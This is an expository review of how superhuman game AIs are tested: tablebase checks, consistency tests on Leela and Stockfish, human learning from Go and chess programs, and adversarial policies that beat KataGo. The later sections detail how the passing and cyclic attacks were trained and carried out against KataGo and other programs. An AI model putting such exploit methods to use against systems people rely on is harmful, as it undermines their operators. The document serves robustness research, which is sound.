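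Chomp avoids this problem because only the result matters. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. On square boards, the standard program found the right move from every winning position in the games examined. On 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, its first move was wrong in all 120 games. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, had argued that games of this type are hard to learn through self-play. They also found chess positions in which Leela struggles because the win depends on parity, roughly whether an odd or even number of moves remains.

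Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the 10 by 11 board, the new program made no mistake in 60 complete games. But when they started it from random positions on the same board, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35. The researchers suggest that perfect games never reach many of these positions, so the program had little chance to learn them. The samples are small and come from three training runs, but six errors are enough to show that a program can play perfectly from the normal start and still make mistakes from other positions.

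### Consistency where nobody knows the answer

No table can say whether a program has correctly evaluated a chess position with twenty pieces. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions instead. If two positions must have the same true value and the program gives them different values, at least one of its answers is wrong. The contradiction doesn't reveal which one, and both may be. In their notation, a program $f$ is consistent if

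$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

where $P$ is a relation between positions, such as "one is the other rotated", and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between their values, such as "equal".

Researchers tested the chess engine Leela on four rules. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Swapping the two sides' positions, along with the player to move, leaves that player's chances the same. Playing the only legal move can't change the position's value, and neither can playing the best move. To test the last rule, they treated Leela's recommended move as the best one.

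Leela's search used 400 visits per position. Its values run from −1 to +1, like AlphaZero's, so a gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. For each gap size, the table gives the share of tests in which two values differed by more than that amount when they should have agreed.

| Rule | Tests | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
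| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rows are hard to compare because the tests used different positions and methods. For the first row, Fluri and colleagues generated artificial positions with eight pieces, transformed each one seven times and kept the largest gap, which gave Leela more chances to fail. The other three rows used positions from master games. Leela probably did well when the sides were swapped because programs of this type turn the board to face the player to move before the network evaluates it, so the network receives almost the same input both times.

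Small gaps between two estimates matter little. Under perfect play every position is worth exactly −1, 0 or +1, so a value of 0.3 can only be an estimate, and estimates may differ slightly. A large gap after a rotation is more serious, because it means that the estimate depends on the board's orientation. With the two rules about moves, a gap can also arise because the second search starts one move later and finds something new. The first value was still wrong, and sometimes the move was too. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force mate.

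More search reduced the failures but did not remove them. For recommended moves, the gap exceeded 0.25 in 11.2 per cent of cases with a single visit, 0.5 per cent with 100, 0.2 per cent with 400 and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. No gap exceeded 0.75 with 3,200 visits. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 visits made failures between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the gap. A program in a serious match searches far more than this, so the published rates probably overstate how often Leela's evaluations are inconsistent there.

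Studies of Stockfish support the same conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Méndez and colleagues found contradictions under every rule they tried, in more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these results at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, they report a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared. Fluri and colleagues also found that Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when each had enough search to match Leela's strength. The old version had to search about fifty times as many positions to reach that strength, and it was no more consistent than the neural network when both searched equally far.

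Random testing may miss the worst failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to breed positions. It starts with 1,000 random boards, keeps those with the largest gaps after a half-turn, and mixes and alters them over 20 generations. Against Leela with 1,600 visits, it found gaps over 0.75 in up to 0.2 per cent of positions, compared with 0.01 per cent in the random sample, so the measured failure rate depends heavily on how the positions are chosen.

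Hu and colleagues ran similar tests on six general-purpose language models of late 2025, which read each position as a line of text. Even the most consistent model gave a position and its half-turn rotation values within three pawns of each other in only 10.6 per cent of pairs. Many of the failures were refusals to evaluate the rotated position. There were 1,367 of these, and in 1,324 of them the models wrongly called the position illegal or impossible, often because they had counted an extra king. Leela receives the board directly and can't misread it in this way, so its contradictions come from its evaluation and search.

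Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of skill. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass, and a Go program that misjudges a ring of stones may make the same mistake when the board is rotated. A tablebase would catch a consistent error, but only in the positions it covers. Fluri and colleagues' artificial chess positions have eight pieces and no pawns. Bourzutschky has computed endings of that kind, so his tables could show which of Leela's two values was further from the correct result.

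## Whether people can learn the machines' ideas

Tablebases can only certify moves in chess positions with few pieces. For other chess positions and for Go, people can provide another kind of evidence by studying a program's strange moves and trying them against each other. Suppose a professional learns an odd corner move from KataGo and starts winning more games with it. The move probably works for a reason that has to do with Go, because human opponents are unlikely to share the peculiar weaknesses of a program that trained against itself. By this argument, a strange strategy reflects general knowledge of the game if people can learn it and use it to beat other people. The evidence that people learn from the programs is much stronger than the evidence that what they learn helps them win.

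### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded nearly 5.9 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either one. The quality score is

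$$100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where each $W$ is a chance of winning in per cent. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100, and a player whose move lowers the estimate from 52 to 49 per cent scores 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move at which its sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, while a full game lasts about 240.

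The quality of human Go play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016. It then rose sharply, and players began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Familiar moves improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points, and novel moves by 1.11.

These gains are small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and simple addition gives a total gain of about 18 percentage points. Early in a game, however, winning chances are very sensitive to the score. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale reports that one point of compensation changes White's estimated chance of winning on an empty board from 44 to 60 per cent. By that rough conversion, professionals gained a little over one point of territory in the opening, compared with the roughly 18 points that Shin Jin-seo's handicap against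 KataGo was worth.

The study's title credits the improvement to novelty, but the data support this only weakly. Novel moves scored 0.61 points below familiar ones before 2016 and were still 0.09 points below afterwards. Each game has at most one novel move by this definition, so novel moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the total gain. A new move might lead to better moves later, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

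There is stronger evidence that the new programs caused Go players to improve. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army had no access to the programs. These players did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. A general improvement in training or talent would probably have helped both groups.

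### Memorised patterns and a grader that is also the teacher

Players could have got better scores just by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. They removed the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the quality of the rest still improved. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 per cent of games were already new by move 21, as did the quality of replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. They also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before the programs appeared, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

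tuesdaybornwhale finds none of this convincing, because Go players memorise patterns for one corner at a time and not whole games. Two familiar corners can easily add up to a board that nobody has seen before. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the position was new to a database of 80,000 games by move 7, yet both players were still playing memorised local moves at move 36. Early positions also often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know many of them. A player who avoids KataGo's first choice may be playing its third from memory.

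This objection seems right about the tests, which rule out memorising whole games but not memorising corner sequences. Such memorisation would also explain why an earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), found the improvement concentrated in the first 60 moves. But the blogger goes too far in concluding that professionals have not improved in the part of the game that matters most. Late in a game one side is often far ahead, and a mistake that loses it several points may barely change its chances of winning. A measure based on those chances could easily miss a real improvement.

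Memorised patterns can still contain knowledge. A player who memorises a better corner sequence plays the corner better, just as a pupil who memorises a correct formula gets correct answers. But the player may not know how to respond to an unexpected move, and can't apply the idea elsewhere.

Another problem is that professionals study with KataGo and similar programs, and KataGo then grades their moves. If it misjudges a position and players copy the mistake, their scores go up. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves and found that players agreed more often with the program's suggestions as their measured quality improved. Both groups of researchers were therefore partly measuring how often players agreed with the programs they studied with.

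*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes replays of 300 years of human Go games, in which players' moves increasingly matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose fastest after 2017, but it was already rising in earlier centuries, when nobody could have copied the program. Players moved toward its choices as they discovered more about Go, which suggests that its evaluations of moves reflect something about the game as well as its own tendencies.

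*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of change beyond the opening. The researchers measured how much the outcome in one part of the board depends on the other parts. They used KataGo to estimate who would own each point, then added a stone at a random empty point, ran the estimate again, and noted which groups and contested areas changed together. After many such trials, they combined the links between all the parts into one number called tension, which is high when a single move can affect several fights at once.

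Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves and found that the total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. Modern professionals come close to the level of Leela Zero, another self-taught Go program. But they have not become more like the programs by simple measures such as the distance between successive moves, so they have not just copied where programs place stones. Something more general than corner patterns may have spread. AlphaGo and its successors can't explain the whole rise, though, because it began eight years before AlphaGo, when computer Go was much weaker. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games, and random moves produce even more.

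### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals chose for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZro* (2025; first version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead took ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and tried to teach them to people.

For every position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$, so that the product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had also examined. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that satisfied

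$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

where $z^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z^{-}$ from the worse one. In words, the concept has to be at least as strong in the good line as in the bad one all the way along. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in its training.

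Most of the many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's moves in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on such positions, then checked whether it chose the final version's moves in new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers counted a concept as novel only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

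The novelty test can show that an idea is uncommon in human games, but not that no grandmaster knows it. One concept that passed the test combines familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and continues to develop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn has advanced, and would lose if it had not.

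Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
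| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but almost half the total gain came from the one who started with no correct answers, and whose score therefore could not fall. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the published results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the result is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

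The lack of a control group matters more, because a grandmaster who has seen a dozen solutions with quiet, unnatural moves might start looking for such moves in every puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it. They did run a control with the student networks, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way. World champions are scarce, but the researchers could have used slightly weaker grandmasters for this comparison.

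### Whether play has become more uniform

If most professionals learn from the same few programs, they may start to play alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined this in professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. Before the first public program of the new kind appeared in February 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of all patterns played. Their share soon reached 37 per cent. The chance that two corners picked at random show the same pattern rose from about one in 200 to one in 20.

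The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, and it soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of corners. The best players changed most, and in 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns begun by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that understanding a move without an explanation takes great skill. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later game, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

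Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reached a milder conclusion from 118,348 human games played since 1600. He looked mainly at the first two moves of each game. Their diversity was lowest in 2012 and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. The two results are compatible, because players can begin in slightly more varied ways and then follow the same few sequences in the corners.

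Beheim also points out that the main families of openings survived, even though programs that had never seen a human game could have rejected them all. That makes the programs' openings look less alien. In chess, 60 per cent of the experts surveyed for *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI has flattened differences in style, but this figure reflects their opinions rather than an analysis of games.

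When professionals all play alike, a move's popularity is weaker evidence of its quality, because professionals also follow authority. Beheim gives an example from 1996, when the great player Go Seigen criticised a certain eighth move. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable record, but it soon vanished from professional play. A corner pattern that KataGo rates highly might likewise spread on KataGo's authority, whether or not it is better.

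### Teachability and transfer

A skill may be real even if it is impossible to teach, so people's failure to learn a strategy is weak evidence that the strategy is unsound. Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo can often calculate two lines to the end and still not know which is better, because he would be winning by seven or eight points in both. Morse says no person can match KataGo's judgement of such positions. Learners can only test their guesses against KataGo, one position at a time. The 549-move tablebase win is perfect play, but nobody seems able to learn anything general from it.

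An exploit can also be easy to teach. Morse says the weakness behind the cyclic attack became famous because people could understand it easily. Teachability is a poor measure of how deep a piece of Go knowledge is, since it would rank the cyclic attack above KataGo's judgement of a close position.

Winning against many different opponents is a better test, but the opponents should be strong and know what is coming. Beginners at chess, for example, learn a four-move checkmate that beats many other beginners but fails against anyone who has seen it. Ideally the opponents should also have learned from different sources, because players who all study with KataGo may overlook the same refutation. Players who study with KataGo don't always accept its recommendations, however. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo has pointed out some in his own games that he believes are errors.

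The new corner patterns do fairly well by this standard. Professionals have used them for years in prize games against opponents who could study every reply in advance, and a simple trick would probably not have lasted. Games from 2017 between professionals who had studied with a program and those who had not would give more direct evidence, after adjusting for each player's earlier rating. The test of AlphaZero's chess concepts was much easier, because the grandmasters only had to solve puzzles, with AlphaZero's own moves as the answers.

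## Programs trained to find a weakness

Researchers have trained programs to beat KataGo by finding positions that it plays badly. Such a program is called an adversarial policy, or "adversary". It is trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim, using ordinary legal moves. The victim doesn't learn between games, so a mistake that the adversary finds once will still be there in the next game.

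### From simulated robots to Go

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs that could beat simulated robot players which had learned through long self-play. In one game two humanoid robots play out a football penalty, and in another they compete in a round arena. However, Wang and colleagues note that the beaten players were worse than people at such games, and that an opponent could often win just by making them move slightly differently. A player far above human level might have no such weakness.

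Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested a much stronger victim in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game under perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the exploitability of a player $\pi$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[\,u(b_1, \pi) + u(b_2, \pi)\,\bigr]$$

where $b_1$ is the best opponent when it moves first, $b_2$ is the best opponent when it moves second, and $u$ is that opponent's average result. The figure is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a player that always loses to its best opponent. Nobody can compute the best opponent in a game as large as Go. But any opponent that researchers manage to train gives a minimum, because the best one must do at least as well. An adversary that wins 90 per cent of its games, half of them with each colour, shows that the victim's exploitability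 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The victim in Go was a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues read the published results as showing that the trained opponent won 90 per cent of its games when the victim did not search and 65 per cent when the victim used 800 visits per move. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly better than any human. The estimate is wide because the replica never played people or KataGo, and outsiders can't run it.

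Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of the program. A version with a modified training method beat the standard one in about 77 per cent of their games but seemed easier to exploit. It lost roughly 40 per cent of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, compared with 20 per cent for the standard version. The comparison is uncertain because these opponents were far from the best possible. When the researchers trained an opponent against a victim that hardly searched at first and increased the victim's search in steps, the opponent's win rate rose to around 90 per cent.

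### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

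The adversary played all its training games against a frozen KataGo, rather than against itself as in self-play. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because it would also have learned to imitate KataGo if it had trained on KataGo's turns.

The researchers also had to change the tree search. A normal search models the opponent as playing about as well as the program itself, so it rejects any trap that has a good answer. The adversary's search instead samples each of KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo finds the one right answer, and the network gives that answer a probability of 0.02. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the trap is worth −1 against a perfect opponent but 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96 against KataGo's network, so the adversary will set it.

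This model of KataGo is exact only if KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it is stronger than the model. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at every simulated reply, but the compute required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits, so they used the model without search for training.

The adversary's network started from random parameters and was small, needing about 1/48 as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's strongest rated network. A network that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers trained the adversary against increasingly strong opponents. It first faced an early network from KataGo's training history, all of which the project publishes, and moved on to a later one when it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two training runs, it then faced the strongest rated network with increasing amounts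 of search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and had to win three quarters of its games before each increase.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest rated network playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network plays at the level of a weak professional under that condition. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

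The adversary secured one corner, scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, and let KataGo surround nearly everything. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The match used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer play, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. A stray stone therefore keeps the area around it from counting, even if the stone could never have survived, unless the stones surrounding it are already provably safe. The adversary won because it scored its corner, while KataGo scored little for the large areas that contained stray stones.

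In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After the last move before it passed, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points but lost by 86.

Many people thought this had more to do with the rules than with Go. When human players finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily under that procedure. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the first version of the work argued that KataGo was built for people and was playing by human rules. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise states that the adversary still loses "based on realistic judgments".

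Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained on several sets of rules, that this one was at least as common as any other, and that the network receives the current rules as input. They had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. So KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on. The critics are still right that a person watching the game would say KataGo had won, and it takes little knowledge of Go to see how to prevent the loss.

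The researchers then blocked the passing attack by prohibiting KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. This hardly changed KataGo's strength, since the restricted version won 461 of 1,000 games against the normal one when both used 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the restricted version. The first version of the work, from 2022, contained only the passing attack. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary, using about 109 times as much computation.

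The restriction on passing also created a new weakness. In some positions, called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so neither side wants to move. A player who isn't allowed to pass may have to, and one trial adversary learned to win this way. It lost to the unrestricted version of KataGo, so a win against only the restricted version could result from the restriction itself. The researchers therefore tested their main new adversary against both versions.

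### The cyclic attack in one game

The new adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a large connected chain of stones that forms a loop around other stones. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a team member who plays at 6 dan, a strong amateur rank. KataGo played black, with the restriction on passing and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary in this game was an earlier version than the one with the best results.

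The adversary opened badly. By move 9 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent, and Pelrine thought a human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage in a serious match. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it often ignored moves there.

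At move 74 the adversary began to use its dead stones. KataGo's stones around them gradually closed into a ring, and over more than a hundred moves the adversary built a wall outside it. Pelrine found several straightforward moves that could still have saved the ring, and thought a player with only a few months' experience might have seen one. KataGo played elsewhere, and at move 189 the adversary made escape impossible. KataGo lost by 83.5 points after 298 moves.

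In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until very late, often falling only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, where KataGo used 4,096 visits, the estimate fell from 91 per cent at move 248 to below 1 per cent at move 250, and was back above 99 per cent at move 254. It was below 1 per cent at move 266, 99 per cent at move 268 and below 1 per cent again at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once.

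### Results and the effect of search

Wang and colleagues report these results for the fully trained adversary, which used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Restricted from passing | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
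| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that KataGo is already stronger than any human at 128 visits, far fewer than the 4,096 used in these games. The results were similar with and without the restriction, so the adversary was not exploiting the repair. With games split equally between black and white, a win rate of 97.3 per cent means an exploitability of at least 0.946 out of 1.

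The last two rows are less certain. With 50 games, a result of 72 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 83 per cent, so we can't tell from these games how much the second tenfold increase in search helped. KataGo also had to spread the largest searches over many parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. But the adversary clearly still wins most games, even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

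Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as had gone into KataGo. Most of it was spent running KataGo's own large searches late in the curriculum, so the figure gives less reason to suspect that the adversary had simply become a good Go player. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's number. A version from about halfway through training, at 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, already won 94 per cent of its games against the restricted KataGo with 4,096 visits.

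To see how search affects KataGo's play, Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits to an adversary trained only against small searches, and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. With 50,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in five of these positions, and with 500,000 it did so in eight. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In samples of 25 games each, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win against the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves after it against the fully trained one, when KataGo used ten million visits.

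The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five. Because KataGo had already failed in these positions, the result doesn't give an overall failure rate at a billion visits. A search that large can look very far ahead, and the captures were probably not many moves away, so the likelier problem is that KataGo's network overrates whole families of positions with a threatened ring, an error that averaging evaluations can't remove.

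The adversary's win rates understate how often it gets KataGo into a vulnerable position. In all ten of the lost games that Pelrine examined, the adversary had got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but didn't. Sometimes this was because it modeled KataGo as a player that doesn't search, so it delayed the capture and KataGo defended.

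### How badly the adversary plays

*Human games*, another page on the project's website, lists the scores of games that Tony Wang, a novice, played against the adversaries. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. A novice can beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals. This circular pattern is called non-transitivity.

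The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, so it chose moves meant to trap KataGo rather than a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attack also works poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

As training went on, the adversary won more often against strong KataGo networks but less often against a very early, weak one. Pelrine attributes this to the weak network playing many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happen to save the large group. The stronger networks had learned not to waste moves like that. They win more games as a result, but skipping the defence is safe only for a player that can tell when a group is in danger.

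Even simpler opponents could beat some networks. The researchers wrote one that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. It won every game against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training when that network had no search and no restriction on passing. Searching with four visits per move made such losses much rarer. None of these crude opponents did well against the strongest network when its passing was restricted, so the cyclic adversary must have learned something harder to find.

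### Other programs, and wins by hand

The cyclic attack sometimes beats programs from other projects, which suggests that the weakness is not confined to one network. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other self-taught programs at settings they consider superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). These rates are low, but a novice would expect to win no games. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted its new opponents' moves.

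Pelrine's own games are better evidence that the other programs have the same weakness. He studied the adversary's games and then used the method himself, without computer help during play. One Go player writes in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* about having mistakenly assumed that the adversary must be a strong player in general and that no human could copy it.

To use the method, the player first places a group of stones that the program will surround, then surrounds the program's ring from outside, and finally makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, the player must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. Its network in that game was newer than the one the adversary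 had trained against.

He also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. These results aren't directly comparable with the adversary's, because Leela Zero could use 40,000 visits against the adversary. But they suggest that much of the adversary's difficulty against Leela Zero came from playing as if it faced KataGo, since a person can adapt the plan to the program's moves.

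On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the same program three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time. With nine stones, the program had his inner group surrounded almost from the start, and at move 141 his outer wall still had many gaps. The program could have made its stones safe in several ways but did not, and it resigned after he captured them.

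The objection about scoring rules doesn't apply to these wins, because the captured stones come off the board. The wins also show that the exploit is a plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves. Other players have since used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. But Pelrine is a strong amateur, so his results don't show how often a weaker player could succeed. The later steps need accurate play, even if a novice could see the danger to the ring.

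### Rings in ordinary games

The 97.3 per cent is KataGo's chance of losing to an opponent that aims for a ring in every game. The weakness's effect in ordinary play depends on the share of games in which a ring comes under threat without anyone planning it. If that happened in one game in 10,000, to take an invented figure, KataGo could misjudge every such ring and still lose no more than one extra game in 10,000. Wang and colleagues did not measure this share, and could not have done so with their design, because the adversary produces rings on purpose.

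The weakness probably affects only a very small share of positions. People had used KataGo for study and practice since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. David Wu already suspected that Go programs misjudge groups that form a ring, but such groups are very uncommon in normal games, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. The ring also needs space. On smaller boards, the adversary won only at 12 by 12 or above, and 12 by 12 was the smallest size on which it built the ring.

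The weakness therefore matters little to a professional who uses KataGo to study an opening. But it matters to someone who runs a Go program on a public server as soon as one opponent learns the method, which the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains. So how often the weakness matters can change quickly, even if the program stays the same.

Searching for an adversary also doesn't show how many other weaknesses there are. The passing attack looked like KataGo's weak point until the researchers blocked it, trained for longer, and found another. If training finds nothing, there may be no weakness, or finding it may just take more computation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) discovered this when they tried to make KataGo safe, as they report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

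### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for errors in positions much closer to those in ordinary games. They started from real game records and added one or two stones that should have made no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that the other side already held. A stone counted as meaningless only if KataGo, with 800 visits, rated playing it within ten percentage points of passing. They then looked for positions in which the program under test chose a good move before the change but afterwards chose one that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

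In one example, KataGo with 50 visits could capture a large white group. After the researchers added two stones in unimportant places, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. By adding one or two stones, they found an error of this kind in every game when KataGo used no search, and in 68 per cent of the games when it used 50 visits. With only one added stone and 50 visits, they found an error in 21 per cent. Fifty visits is a small search, and Wang and colleagues judged KataGo to be clearly above human level only from about 128 visits. A game counted if at least one of hundreds of thousands of candidate positions led to an error. A randomly placed stone would rarely cause one.

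Three amateurs then looked at 100 of the examples. In 90 per cent of cases, they quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless. When the program had played without search, they could always see that its new move was wrong. When it had searched, they could confirm this in only 70 per cent of cases, because search had removed the most obvious mistakes. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be in positions that people also find hard.

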